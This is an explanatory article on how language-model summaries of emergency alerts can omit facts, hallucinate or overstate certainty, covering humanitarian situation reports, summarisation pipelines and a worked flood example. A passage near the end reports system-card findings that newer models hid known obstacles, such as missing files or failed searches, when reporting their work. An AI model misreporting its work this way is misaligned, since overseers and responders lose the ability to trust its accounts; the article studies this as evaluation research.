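# AI-generated situation summaries in crisis response: omission, hallucination and misplaced confidence

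## What a situation report is and how a summary can fail

An AI-generated situation summary is a short account of an emergency that a large language model (LLM) drafts from incoming messages. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in response to instructions. The messages include sensor warnings, notes from emergency calls, official notices, news items and social media posts. Emergency managers, aid agencies and military staffs use the summaries to find out what has happened without reading every message. Each message is an alert, and the alerts in order of arrival form a stream. A briefing is the short text the model writes from the stream for people who must decide or act.

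The briefing has an older relative, the situation report or sitrep, which people write by hand.

### The document

The United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates the organisations that respond to large disasters and publishes situation reports (sitreps) that anyone can read. OCHA's *Situation Report (Sitrep)*, an entry in its guidance for staff, defines the sitrep as a concise operational document that supports coordination and gives an update on needs, response and gaps (needs that nobody is meeting). The readers are aid agencies, the government of the affected country, donors, civil society groups and headquarters. Most of them are also listed as sources, so a sitrep largely compiles information that its readers provided.

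A situation report is also a request for money. In its June 2010 catalogue of publications, OCHA called it a tool for mobilising resources. ChildFund Alliance (2026), a network of children's charities, gives its members a template that ends with a budget requirement. Five of the template's nine fields come before any account of events: a contact, the place, the name of the emergency, the dates covered and the report's number. Readers can use these to check whether the report is still current and whom to call about it.

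Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, likewise says that a situation report is "not simply a summary" but a dated and attributed document. Kumar had a language model list the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck south-eastern Africa in 2019, then reduced the list to 15. Most cover the crisis and the response, including casualties, displacement, disease, damage, food, water, shelter, schooling, funding and access for aid workers. Two concern the report itself: its date and issuing details, and the attribution of its facts.

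Under the 2010 catalogue, the first sitrep goes out within about 24 hours of an emergency, followed by one a day, then one every two or three days as the situation settles. The current guidance is looser and calls only for frequent sitreps early on.

*A Fundamentally Confused Document* (Finn and Oreglia, 2016) gives the fullest account of who writes sitreps. Finn and Oreglia spoke to more than a hundred people in and around OCHA in 2008 and 2009 and examined 101 of its sitreps. The sitrep has changed since then, as they acknowledge, but nobody seems to have repeated the study on that scale. Junior staff typically wrote the reports, using facts they gathered from other agencies in meetings and by telephone. Managers in the country office, and often in Geneva or New York, then edited the text, a step OCHA calls clearance. Where OCHA had no office in the country, a desk officer at headquarters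 might build the report from emails and passages copied from ReliefWeb, OCHA's public library of humanitarian documents.

Large donors told Finn and Oreglia that they checked OCHA sitreps with their own contacts and never allocated money based on a sitrep alone. Aid workers near the disaster mostly relied on meetings. One OCHA manager remarked that by the time someone was writing the sitrep, "tents are already going somewhere." The traditional sitrep is therefore one of several inputs to funding decisions, and it also serves as the version of events that everyone can cite.

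Evacuation and dispatch rely on quicker, more local messages, and AI tools are entering this work too. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission, lists evacuation planning, emergency call handling and written summaries for responders among the uses of AI. The EU's AI Act classifies software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk. The UN's emergency fund has also used HDX Signals, an OCHA alert service with AI-written summaries, to inform allocations of more than $46 million, according to OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data.

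### Why agencies turn to language models

The most obvious reason is the volume of material. ReliefWeb carries material from more than 4,000 sources. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) collected documents on 13 emergencies and found between 47 (Hurricane Beryl in Jamaica) and 143 (the Israel-Hamas war) for a single week of one emergency. Those are reports and news articles, which have at least been edited. Social media is far worse. HumAID, a collection of disaster tweets that Kumar used, was drawn from about 24 million posts.

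Few people are available to read it all. According to LT4CPR's *Shared Task*, the announcement of a 2026 research competition in automatic sitrep writing, people usually compile a sitrep by hand within the first 24 hours and update it daily after that. Finn and Oreglia found that experienced officers avoided this unpopular, low-status work. They also found that charities lacked the staff to send OCHA a weekly account of their activities, but complained when a sitrep left them out. The Centre for Humanitarian Data describes one Nigerian aid group, GOALPrime, that spent months collecting and assessing data before it could design a programme or ask for funds. The Centre gives this example while advertising its own product, but the complaint is common.

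Language differences add to the work. People in a flood post and call in the language they speak at home, but the report usually has to be in English or French. LT4CPR, the workshop behind the competition, focuses on places where many languages are spoken, including languages with little digital text, and on informal channels of communication.

AI-generated reports are also cheap. In Kumar's study, generating 264 reports and asking other models some 16,000 questions about reports cost a recorded $31.35.

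### What a model does when it summarises

A language model receives the instruction and the source text as one long input. It then generates the summary a word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. The sources strongly influence which continuations are likely, so the summary usually describes the right event. But this basic procedure does not check finished sentences against the sources, although some developers add that step.

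Extractive summarising, the older and more cautious way to shorten a text, picks out the important sentences and copies them. Unless someone tells it to quote, an LLM does abstractive summarising, which means it writes new sentences that condense the original ones.

OCHA's 2010 catalogue reproduces the first page of its Situation Report 18 on the Haiti earthquake, dated 5 February 2010. According to that page, Haiti's prime minister had declared on 3 February that the death toll could be as high as 200,000. The government's Civil Protection Agency was still verifying figures and had not updated its count of 112,405 dead since 28 January.

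An extractive summary might copy only the sentence about the prime minister. Every word would be genuine, but the reader would see a politician's upper estimate without the official count. An abstractive summary might say, "Officials put the death toll at between 112,000 and 200,000." This is shorter and arguably more useful, but slightly wrong, because no official gave a range. The lower number was a count, and the higher one was the prime minister's guess a week later. Copying sentences protects against invented facts, but the summary can still omit facts in sentences the software did not select.

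### Omission, hallucination and misplaced confidence

An omission is a fact that the reader needed but the briefing left out. The Haiti report, which people wrote, contains an example. Its highlights state that there had been no notification of events with epidemic potential. They leave out six suspected cases of measles, a disease the Americas had eliminated, which appear further down the page. Doctors had ruled out three of them and were still investigating the other three, all in the town of Jacmel. The omission matters little to a donor in Geneva, but those cases are the most important information in the document for a vaccination team packing for Jacmel. It therefore makes no sense to count omissions without first deciding who the reader is, which is a large part of why they are hard to measure.

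A hallucination is a statement in a briefing that the material given to the model does not support. Suppose a briefing on Haiti reads, "The Civil Protection Agency has confirmed 200,000 deaths." The source mentions both the agency and the number, but the agency had not confirmed that figure. This error is harder to catch than an invented number, because a hurried checker who searches the source for "200,000" will find it. SAPEA uses the word for output that sounds plausible but is wrong. The definition here also covers true statements that the source does not support. For example, a model may add a district's correct population from its training data, but the responder cannot tell where the figure came from or how old it is.

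Misplaced confidence is certainty that exceeds what the evidence warrants. It can be in the text, as when a summary states "The earthquake killed 200,000 people" but omits the source's "could be as high as", the speaker and the date. It can also be in the reader, who may take a carefully hedged sentence as settled because it arrived in a tidy format. Human authors also show misplaced confidence. The same Haiti report gives the number of people leaving Port-au-Prince as "around 482,349", a figure that nobody had revised for eight days. Checklists do not necessarily help. Professional sitreps contain hedged figures, yet none of Kumar's 15 kinds of information records hedging, so a briefing could drop every "unconfirmed" without scoring lower on that list. Hedging is missing because the model had filed the hedges under several different names, and no single group was large enough to be included.

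These failures differ in who can catch them. A false statement is visible on the page, so someone who knows the Civil Protection Agency may find it odd that the count jumped by almost 90,000 and can call to ask. Misplaced confidence also leaves a sentence that a reader might suspect, although the reader needs the source to see what was dropped from it. An omission leaves no such sentence. A checker who goes through the briefing line by line will find every statement correct and pass it, and only a person who has the full text, or who has just come back from Jacmel, will notice that three measles cases are missing.

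A fixed template helps readers notice some omissions, because an empty "dates covered" field is easier to spot than a missing sentence. But it can mislead readers when a section is filled in but lacks important details. Kumar found that machine drafts could cover the expected topics about as fully as professional reports while giving few of the official figures.

### The price of an error and the price of a late report

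If a summary of a business meeting is wrong, somebody usually corrects it at the next meeting. There is less room for error in a crisis, partly because the facts change quickly. The highest figure in circulation for Haiti went from 112,405 to 200,000 in six days, so a briefing that gave either number without its date would have misled people even if it had copied the number correctly.

Decisions are also hard to reverse. A truck that has taken water tanks up one valley is not available in the next valley that afternoon. One OCHA officer told Finn and Oreglia about a flood for which estimates of the number of displaced people ranged from 6,000 to 600,000. The team wasted a lot of effort and could not work out whom it was supposed to help. A briefing that gave only one of those numbers would have been easier to read and much easier to act on, but it would have hidden the uncertainty.

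SAPEA's review cites a long line of research in which time pressure and deep uncertainty change how people take in information and make them prone to bias. Those with the most reason to check a briefing often have the least time to do so. Errors in a sitrep also spread when other authors paste from it and officials cite it. One donor saw a benefit in sharing the same information: "Things go better when there's common information, a common viewpoint, even when it's wrong." That may be true of coordination meetings, but it is little help to people in a valley that the common viewpoint left out. Large donors' habit of cross-checking helps catch errors, but it takes staff and contacts that a small charity or a county emergency office may not have.

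The reports that language models might replace have their own problems with lateness, gaps and low readership. The remark about the tents concerns lateness, and each round of clearance takes time. *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (Reuters, 2025) covers the UN's own finding that one in five of its reports is downloaded fewer than 1,000 times. That figure includes all types of UN report, so it is weak evidence about sitreps in particular, but Decostanzi and colleagues also mention poor readership among the problems with current practice. Automation might not fix this, since making reports cheaper to produce could simply increase the number that go unread.

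The stronger criticism of human-written sitreps concerns their content. All 101 that Finn and Oreglia examined described what agencies were doing, but few compared this with what was still lacking, which readers most wanted to know. Usually the writers did not know this themselves. Sometimes they knew but could not publish it, because the host government could shut the operation down. One donor recalled a crisis in which OCHA's sitreps put the number of people affected at 3,000 for weeks, while other sources put it at 60,000. OCHA could not correct the figure without an authorised reassessment from the government. A language model working from those sitreps would have reported 3,000, and a check of its briefing against its sources would have found no error.

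## How a stream of alerts becomes a briefing

Software usually collects the alerts, discards some, sorts the rest and picks the ones a language model will read. The model may then write in several rounds, so that the short summary at the top of a briefing condenses longer ones below it. Developers call this sequence a pipeline.

A small invented flood illustrates the stages. The River Lenn has two bridges, Alder Bridge and, a few kilometres downstream, Alderton Bridge. The ambulances are waiting on the west bank, and the Rowan House care home is on the east. Twelve messages arrive in one morning.

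| No. | Time | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 05:40 | River gauge | Level at Alderton 3.9 m and rising. Flood warning level is 3.5 m. |
| 2 | 06:05 | Police | Alder Bridge closed to all traffic, water on the road. |
| 3 | 06:20 | Social media | Corran Dam has gone!! Get out now (repost) |
| 4 | 06:35 | Weather service | Heavy rain should ease from midday. |
| 5 | 06:45 | Emergency call note | Rowan House care home asks for evacuation. 23 residents, 9 cannot walk. Water at back door. |
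| 6 | 06:50 | Social media | Corran Dam has gone!! Get out now (repost) |
| 7 | 07:05 | County council | Rest centre open at Alderton School. |
| 8 | 07:15 | Social media | Omg. Corran Dam has gone!! Get out now (repost) |
| 9 | 07:40 | Highways engineer | Alderton Bridge closed until further notice, damage to a pier. |
| 10 | 08:00 | Power company | 340 homes without power in Lower Alderton. |
| 11 | 08:20 | Police | Alder Bridge reopened to all traffic. |
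| 12 | 08:30 | River gauge | Level at Alderton 4.3 m, rising more slowly. |

Messages 3, 6 and 8 all repeat a single post that is not itself in the stream, and the dam's operator has sent nothing. A duty officer who read all twelve messages would see that Rowan House needs ambulances, that ambulances can cross at Alder Bridge but not at Alderton Bridge, and that someone should call the dam's operator.

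### From messages to a first draft

The system first collects material from the sources its developers have connected and turns it into a set of dated texts. *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025) describes a fairly simple pipeline that Nemkova, Polat and colleagues built with the United Nations Development Programme for reports on conflict. The user enters a country and two dates. The software then queries four databases: GDELT, which indexes news stories about political events; ACLED, which records political violence and deaths; ReliefWeb; and the World Bank's economic statistics. It downloads the full news articles and uses a fixed template to turn the numbers into sentences, so that the later stages can handle everything as text.

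In the flood, a system whose feeds include only public posts and official notices would never receive message 5, because the care home telephoned.

Next, the software removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, so it would delete message 6. It might keep message 8, which has an extra word at the front, depending on how much difference it tolerates. If the developers loosen the rule to catch message 8, the software is more likely to delete one of the bridge closures as a copy of the other. Structured data makes this easier. OCHA's HDX Signals receives displacement records that already carry an event number. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's documentation page *Internal displacements*, the software keeps the recommended figure for each event or, if there is none, the latest entry. Social media posts have no event numbers. Repetition can be a problem even with edited text.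 Nemkova and colleagues removed duplicates from their news and ReliefWeb material, but repeated information was still among the most common complaints from the two UN staff who assessed the finished reports.

Relevance filtering keeps the remaining messages that seem useful. A classifier, meaning a program that assigns labels, might sort them into categories such as damage, requests for help and road conditions, and discard jokes and prayers. This stage does not test whether a message is true. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) criticises many automated reporting systems for treating all posts that pass the filter as equally plausible. The dam rumour would pass, since a failed dam would be the most important news of the morning.

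Clustering then groups messages by topic. The software represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It groups texts whose numbers are close together. The flood messages would probably form one group about bridges, one about the dam and one about water and weather. Anything about the care home might be grouped with the rest centre or left on its own.

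In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the collected texts for passages that match a query, and the model receives only those passages along with its instructions. Nemkova and colleagues used a single query, "Conflict and social unrest issues in" followed by the country's name, and passed on the ten closest matches whether the report covered a month or a year. The query also left out the economy, although one of the four feeds contained only economic material. That may help explain why the assessors marked the reports down for their coverage of economic, political, social and humanitarian matters.

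Some systems skip the retrieval stage because recent models can read very long inputs. Twelve short messages would fit easily. Retrieval becomes necessary, or at least much more efficient, when there are tens of thousands.

The model drafts the briefing from the selected passages and a prompt, which contains written instructions. In one prompt, Nemkova and colleagues asked for any important ongoing situation, recent insights, trends and recommendations labelled as experimental, with a source in brackets after each fact. They generated 60 reports, using two models and two prompts for each of 15 combinations of country and period. Assessors judged the reports on yes-or-no questions, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 62% of the possible points and Meta's Llama 3 64%. But when the same assessors compared reports directly, they chose GPT-4o's in 76% of cases.

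If the draft is long, the model summarizes each section, then condenses those summaries into a paragraph for people who will read nothing else. At this point the model is often working from its own earlier text, which may be two or three steps removed from the original messages.

When message 13 arrives, the software can run everything again from the beginning, which takes time and may reword paragraphs whose facts have not changed. It can also give the model the old briefing and the new messages and ask for a revision. This is quicker, but the model has to identify which old sentences are out of date. Someone who knows the Lenn can easily see that message 11 cancels message 2 and doesn't affect message 9, but software that compares words is more likely to miss this.

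At 08:35 the pipeline might produce this briefing:

> The River Lenn is still flooding, and the level at Alderton is 4.3 metres and rising. Multiple reports indicate that Corran Dam has failed. Alderton Bridge, which closed earlier because of floodwater, has reopened to all traffic. About 340 homes are without power, and a rest centre is open at Alderton School. Rain should ease from midday.

The briefing reads well and is mostly correct. Three messages did report the dam failure, but they all came from one rumour, so "multiple reports" overstates the evidence. The sentence about the bridge confuses Alderton Bridge with Alder Bridge, and following it would take a heavy vehicle over a damaged pier. The briefing also omits Rowan House.

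A strong model given only these twelve messages would probably do better. The errors become more likely when the twelve are scattered among twelve thousand others and earlier stages have already determined what the model receives.

### A report built from questions and answers

The framework that Decostanzi and colleagues published in December 2025 has more stages and turns documents into a finished report without human intervention. One model generates the questions that a situation report should answer, and another searches for the answers.

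The documents came from Data Friendly Space, an organisation that develops AI tools for humanitarian analysis. Its collection covers 142 online sources, with about 40% of the documents from ReliefWeb and the rest including news from outlets such as the BBC and Al Jazeera. The researchers defined an event as one place during one week. Software inferred which country each document was about, and a person checked the result. This gave them 1,117 documents on 13 events, six natural disasters and seven conflicts or outbreaks of violence, including the 2024 riots in the UK. Sudan appears twice, in August and September, as separate events, so the test did not involve updating an earlier report.

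A humanitarian document may discuss cholera, blocked roads and funding within a few pages, so the software splits each document into four-sentence segments before identifying topics. A model called ModernBERT turns each segment into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a second program reduces these to ten. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, then finds dense groups of segments. It sets the number of clusters from the data and can leave a segment unassigned as noise.

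The number of clusters ranged from 6 to 32 and was almost unrelated to the number of documents. For the war between Israel and Hamas, 122 documents from a week in May gave 32 clusters, while 143 documents from a week in the autumn gave 7. Changes in the war are unlikely to explain all of that difference. The researchers chose the clustering settings by random search, scoring the results partly with a standard statistical measure and partly with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how coherent the clusters were. The report's list of topics may therefore partly reflect those settings as well as events.

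GPT-4o next reads the segments in a cluster and writes questions about them. It does this three times for variety, then another program removes repetitive questions and keeps six. Humanitarian experts had advised that the questions should be concrete, urgent and non-political. Following this advice, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects any question that is too political, too vague, or about the wrong country or the distant past or future. The researchers labelled 200 questions by hand to test this filter. It kept 76% of the questions they would have kept, and they agreed with 82% of its selections.

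To answer a question, the software rewords it in several ways, searches with each version and merges the ranked results. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes an answer from the retrieved passages alone and adds citations. Because the model sometimes cites the wrong passage, a final step tries to match each claim with a better one. It scores each candidate passage as

score = 0.8 × (word overlap with the claim) + 0.2 × (similarity to the question).

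Neither part of the score measures whether the passage supports the claim. "Alder Bridge closed" and "Alder Bridge reopened" overlap a good deal.

GPT-4o condenses the answers into a summary for each cluster, and into another set of summaries arranged by the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, long-term aims such as good health and quality education that aid agencies often use as headings. The executive summary comes last, and the software retrieves passages for it only from paragraphs already used in the answers. This keeps the summary close to the evidence, but it also excludes any fact that matched no question. In the flood, the care home Rowan House would appear in the executive summary only if it had first appeared in an answer to one of the questions.

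#### What the experts thought of it

Three humanitarian experts rated 150 of the questions. On average they found 84.7% relevant, 84.0% important and 76.4% urgent, but they differed on importance, with one expert considering 94.5% important and another 67.3%. They also complained that some questions picked up a minor detail in a document. One question for a report on a flood asked about occupational safety standards for people in a cash-for-work scheme.

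A larger group of annotators checked 130 answers, ten from each event, and judged 86.3% relevant. Many of the irrelevant answers consisted of a statement that the sources contained no clear answer, followed by speculation. Others repeated the question as a statement. For example, one question was which specific warnings the authorities had issued to aviation about an Indonesian volcano, and the model's answer was that the volcanology agency had issued a warning to aviation.

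The annotators also found that the cited passages fully supported 76.4% of 983 claims. Another 6% had partial support according to the paper's table, or about 10% according to its text. The researchers classed 3.0% of citations as hallucinations. These figures are for GPT-4o as of February 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model in the same pipeline might do better.

For the final test, five experts compared the new framework's reports with those of two other systems, without being told which was which. The other systems were SmartBook, an earlier question-and-answer system built for news articles, and a plain summariser that gives a model all the documents at once and adds no citations. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences should mostly reflect the pipelines. The experts rated the new framework highest for depth, combining sources and identifying what mattered strategically.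 SmartBook did well on ease of use, and the plain summariser received mostly neutral scores. None of the three did particularly well on reliability.

SmartBook discards clusters that contain only two documents, and with this varied material it discarded a substantial part of the collection. Decostanzi and colleagues attribute its good ratings to the shorter, simpler reports that resulted. Experienced readers therefore found the reports easier to use partly because much of the material was missing, and they could hardly have marked SmartBook down for omitting facts they did not know about.

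Three experts preferred the new framework overall. The paper describes them as three of four, although five took part, and does not explain the difference. Either way, the panel was tiny and not very independent. Four of the five worked for UNICEF, which is also one of Kalimeri's affiliations, and the fifth worked for the organisation that supplied the documents. Concealing the systems' names was sensible, but the experts had also advised on the design and may have recognised the report format. Their ratings are decent evidence that professionals find this kind of report useful, but much weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives. No one in the test had to use a report to make a decision.

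Each report cost less than $2 to generate and, on a 2021 laptop, took two or three minutes longer than SmartBook's. The framework processes only text, so it leaves out maps, photographs and tables, which often contain the figures in humanitarian documents. Gaps and contradictions in the documents carry over into the questions and answers.

### HDX Signals: numbers from data, words from a model

HDX Signals uses a language model only to write the text that accompanies each alert. Whether it sends an alert depends on a numerical threshold, and charts show the figures.

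As of November 2026, *HDX Signals*, the overview page of the Centre for Humanitarian Data's documentation, listed data on conflict, displacement, food insecurity, crop conditions, market prices and overall crisis severity. Coverage ranges from 52 locations for food insecurity to 199 for displacement by disasters. The rules are simple enough to check by hand. For conflict, the software adds up the deaths recorded over the past 30 days and creates a signal if the total is at least 100 and the highest in one or three years, according to the centre's *Armed conflict* page. South Sudan met the rule in June 2022 with 527 deaths, a level not seen since early 2019. The newer severity alert requires a national score above 3 on a five-point scale that is also the highest in 12 months, according to the centre's *INFORM Severity Index* page.

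The service signals displacement only when it reaches 5,000 people in a conflict or 50,000 in a disaster, so the flood on the Lenn would never trigger a signal. The service is meant for people who watch many countries over weeks and months and want to know where things have become unusually bad, not for people following one flood over a morning. It does not repeat an identical signal about the same place within six months unless there is a significant change, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's sign-up page.

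Subscribers receive an email with a headline, a chart, a map, a short situation summary and links to the data. When the Centre for Humanitarian Data launched the service in 2024, it put the summary on a grey background, labelled it as AI-generated and named the source of the material.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Prompts* page reproduces the instructions to the model for every dataset except market prices, which has no prompt. Most ask for a summary of no more than three sentences and tell the model to use only the information provided. Most also tell it to avoid specific numbers, and several ban dates. Two of the food insecurity prompts explain that the source text comes from PDF files with tables, which leave "a lot of random numbers" when software extracts the words. The displacement prompt also forbids assigning blame to any party in a conflict.

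This division of labour prevents some of the worst errors. Because the model does not mention figures, it cannot misquote a death toll, attach last month's figure to this month's chart, or turn 5,000 displaced people into 50,000. The figures in the chart come straight from a dataset that anyone can download, so any error would be in the data or the code, where somebody can find it and fix it once.

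This makes the wording vague. A reader may learn that fighting has forced people from several districts but not whether one district accounts for nearly all of them, and the chart shows only the national total. Without dates, a reader cannot tell whether an attack came before or after a ceasefire. Vague sentences are also hard to check. Someone could compare "40,000 people have fled the town" with the source in seconds, but "widespread displacement" fits almost any source. None of the prompts instructs the model to keep words such as "unconfirmed", to name who reported something or to point out what is unknown. Most instruct it to be brief when there is little information, so a short summary might mean that little happened or that little was known.

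The headline prompts push further in this direction. They call for a single ten-word line, like text on a news ticker, that is "simple, clear and punchy" and captures the attention of a reader with no context. They include ten sample headlines for the model to imitate, four of which contain the word "surge" or "surges". One sample, "Complex crisis worsens: conflict, natural disasters, bans, and instability surge," could describe a dozen countries in any recent year. Some alarm is reasonable in a message that goes out only when a number has crossed a threshold. But a ten-word line has no room to express doubt, and it is the part of the email a busy person is most likely to read.

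The model also does not always seem to follow its prompt. The Centre for Humanitarian Data illustrated its account of the service's successes with a signal about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The signal's summary begins "In 2024-2025", although the current displacement prompt forbids dates. The prompt may have been different when the summary was generated. Including the date does no harm and arguably improves the summary.

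#### Money, review and the change of model

The main user is the UN Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which helped to develop the service. The $46 million in allocations that the Centre reported in early 2025 went to seven countries over about six months. In its annual report, the Complex Risk Analytics Fund (CRAF'd, 2026) says that HDX Signals and a statistical model together supported $241 million of CERF's rapid-response money in 29 countries during 2025, including $6 million for Mozambique in December after signals about violence and displacement. The statistical model estimates how large a grant should be, and the report does not separate its contribution from that of the signals. CRAF'd also has an obvious interest in reporting a large number, because it pays for some of the conflict and displacement data behind the signals.

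*CERF Prioritization and Decision-Making* (CERF, 2025) states that CERF's analytical tools do not trigger funding automatically. Signals are one of many ways CERF learns of a crisis, along with calls from country offices, forecasts, press reports and alerts from other funds. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator makes the final decision. The document describes the AI-written summary as contextual information. It also mentions a separate AI tool that can draft the standardised recommendation to the coordinator, so a decision-maker may now receive machine-written text in both the summary and the recommendation.

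The Centre's own examples suggest that the numbers were the most useful part of its signals. CERF was already considering money for the Democratic Republic of the Congo when a signal in January 2025 showed that conflict had displaced more than 900,000 people in several weeks. CERF increased the allocation because the historical trend showed that this was the worst such displacement in over five years. In Namibia, CERF knew about the drought, and the signal showed that the number of people facing acute food insecurity was set to rise from 579,000 to 1.4 million. The International Rescue Committee had also heard about growing insecurity in Haiti before a signal confirmed it. In each case the useful part was a comparison over time, which came from the data. No example shows a sentence by the model changing a decision, so there is little evidence about what would happen if one were wrong.

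The Centre said at the launch in 2024, and again in early 2025, that its staff review every signal before sending it. This is feasible because it expects each dataset to produce signals for no more than 30 to 40 locations a year, or a few hundred signals in total. It did not say either time whether reviewers compare the summary with its sources or just read it for sense. At the launch it also promised regular spot checks for hallucinations, which suggests that it did not expect the review alone to find them all. The Centre has not said how many errors either process found.

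Both statements also date from when GPT-4o wrote the text. The sign-up page still listed that model in January 2026, but by August the prompts page listed GPT-5. GPT-5 may well make fewer mistakes, but nobody has published a comparison of the two models on these prompts. Most of the prompts still include the ban on numbers.

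## How facts are lost on the way to the briefing

The briefing on the River Lenn left out Rowan House, and its text does not show why. The care home's call note may never have reached the software. The software may have filtered it out or merged it into a group of messages about something else. The model may have received the note but missed it among thousands of others, or left it out to keep the briefing short. A better model cannot recover a note it never received, so a developer has to find where the note was lost before trying to fix anything. That means searching the output of each stage, which is possible only if the software saves it.

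### Facts that never enter the stream

A briefing can be only as complete as the stream it summarizes. This limit is the source ceiling, and no later stage can raise it.

Digital streams over-represent people who can post or call. According to message 10, 340 homes in Lower Alderton have no power. Most people there probably still have charged phones at 08:00, but by evening many batteries will be flat and the nearest mobile mast may have failed too. Messages from those streets could therefore decrease as conditions get worse. A village that is cut off looks the same in the stream as one that is fine, because neither sends anything. A duty officer who knows the valley may find the silence odd, but the software has no list of places that should have reported unless a developer supplies one.

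Other reports are missed because of the language they are written in. ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* says that much of the high-priority reporting in languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian never reaches ReliefWeb or similar platforms, though it gives no figure. It adds that more information is in local languages because local organisations are leading more responses. ReliefWeb and the AI company Dataminr built a prototype that translated incoming documents from Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian into English. Staffing changes and a wider reorganisation ended the project before testing was complete, and the translator never went into production.

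Even a finished translator would have solved only part of the problem, because it could translate only the documents ReliefWeb receives. If a Sudanese charity never sent ReliefWeb its Arabic report, that report would still be missing. Systems that draw on ReliefWeb, including those of Nemkova and colleagues and Decostanzi and colleagues, also have this gap.

Tests of completeness can easily miss facts that are absent from the source documents. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, define comprehensiveness as the share of relevant facts in a chosen set of documents that a text includes, and assume that the documents contain all the key information. A briefing could get full marks and still omit a whole district if none of the documents mention it.

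#### When a source fails and nobody mentions it

A source can also become unavailable while the briefing is being prepared. Some newer systems use an agent, a model that runs its own searches and opens pages and files. If the agent gets an error when it tries to open the power company's outage page, it may write the briefing from its other sources. The reader then sees nothing about power cuts and may assume there are none. The agent could prevent this by stating that the page did not load, but agents do not always do so.

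OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), a safety document, covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the two new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says this happened in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

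Those tests show that the problem can get worse from one release to the next, even when a model's other alignment results hold steady. They cover agents reporting on their own work, so they don't measure how often a crisis briefing would hide a failed source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) already listed a similar test, "Broken Search Tool", in its section on deceptive interactions with users. It would be safer to have ordinary software log each failed connection and print the list at the bottom of the briefing than to rely on the model to mention the failures.

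### What filters and clusters drop

Small losses add up quickly when one stage feeds another. The rates below are invented, and they start from 100 important facts.

| Stage | Share of facts kept | Facts left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 90% | 90 |
| Relevance filter | 90% | 81 |
| Clustering | 95% | 77 |
| Retrieval | 85% | 65 |
| Drafting | 85% | 56 |

The total comes from multiplying the rates:

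0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.56

Together, the stages lose 44 facts out of 100, but a developer who tested them one at a time might approve them all because none of these rates looks alarming. Replacing the drafting model with a perfect one would save only nine of the 44 lost facts.

The multiplication assumes that the stages lose facts independently, so a fact that is hard for the filter is no harder than any other for the retrieval software. Real stages probably share some weaknesses. As many as 85 facts could survive if the stages all lost the same ones, but only 45 would if every stage lost different ones. More facts survive when the losses overlap, but people who send difficult messages are worse off, because the same sort of message would go missing every time.

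Repetition protects a fact. With these rates, a single message has about a 65% chance of getting through the first four stages to the model. If three messages contain the same fact and each has that chance independently, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.65)³ ≈ 0.96

Three messages repeat the dam rumour, while only one mentions Rowan House, so the rumour has a better chance of getting past the filter. Its advantage would be smaller than the count suggests, because the three posts are nearly identical and a filter that discards one will probably discard the others. But repetition can also help at the clustering stage, where three similar messages are more likely to form their own group.

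The number of messages about a problem is a poor guide to who needs an ambulance, though it is a reasonable guide to what most people are talking about. Rowan House called once because one call should have been enough, while people repost a dramatic rumour about the dam whether or not they live near it. Any rule that favours large groups of messages puts the care home's call at a disadvantage. Under SmartBook's rule against two-document clusters, a request that appears in a single document could never have its own cluster.

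The request could also be lost if it is grouped into a larger cluster. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example with three messages from train passengers. Two ask about booking tickets and one asks to cancel a ticket and get a refund, but the generated summary is "Questions about booking train tickets." The paper describes this as a built-in limitation of using one summary to represent a whole cluster, and suggests sampling more varied messages and allowing a short list of subtopics. In the flood, software might group the care home's call with the notice about the rest centre and summarise both as "evacuation support in Alderton", which would make a request for rescue read like an offer of help.

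Language models themselves may depend less on repetition. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that how often a kind of information appears in a genre does not by itself predict whether models keep it in a summary. This is only mildly reassuring, because the finding is about types of information rather than repeated alerts, and the filters have already removed reports before the model summarizes the rest.

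### What a model passes over in a long input

Older models used material at the beginning and end of a long input better than material in between, a well-known weakness called "lost in the middle". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving the relevant document to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models. They gave each model 20 documents and a question that only one of the documents answered, then moved that document among five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The small model's gap reached 9.8 points in Spanish. DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, still had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.2. The gaps narrowed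 when models reasoned at length before answering, but longer reasoning takes time that an emergency office may not have.

So a fact's position in the input is now a minor problem for a large model answering a question in English. Summarising is harder to judge because the model has no question to guide its search. Nobody asks the briefing software about Rowan House, so it has to identify the call as important without being prompted.

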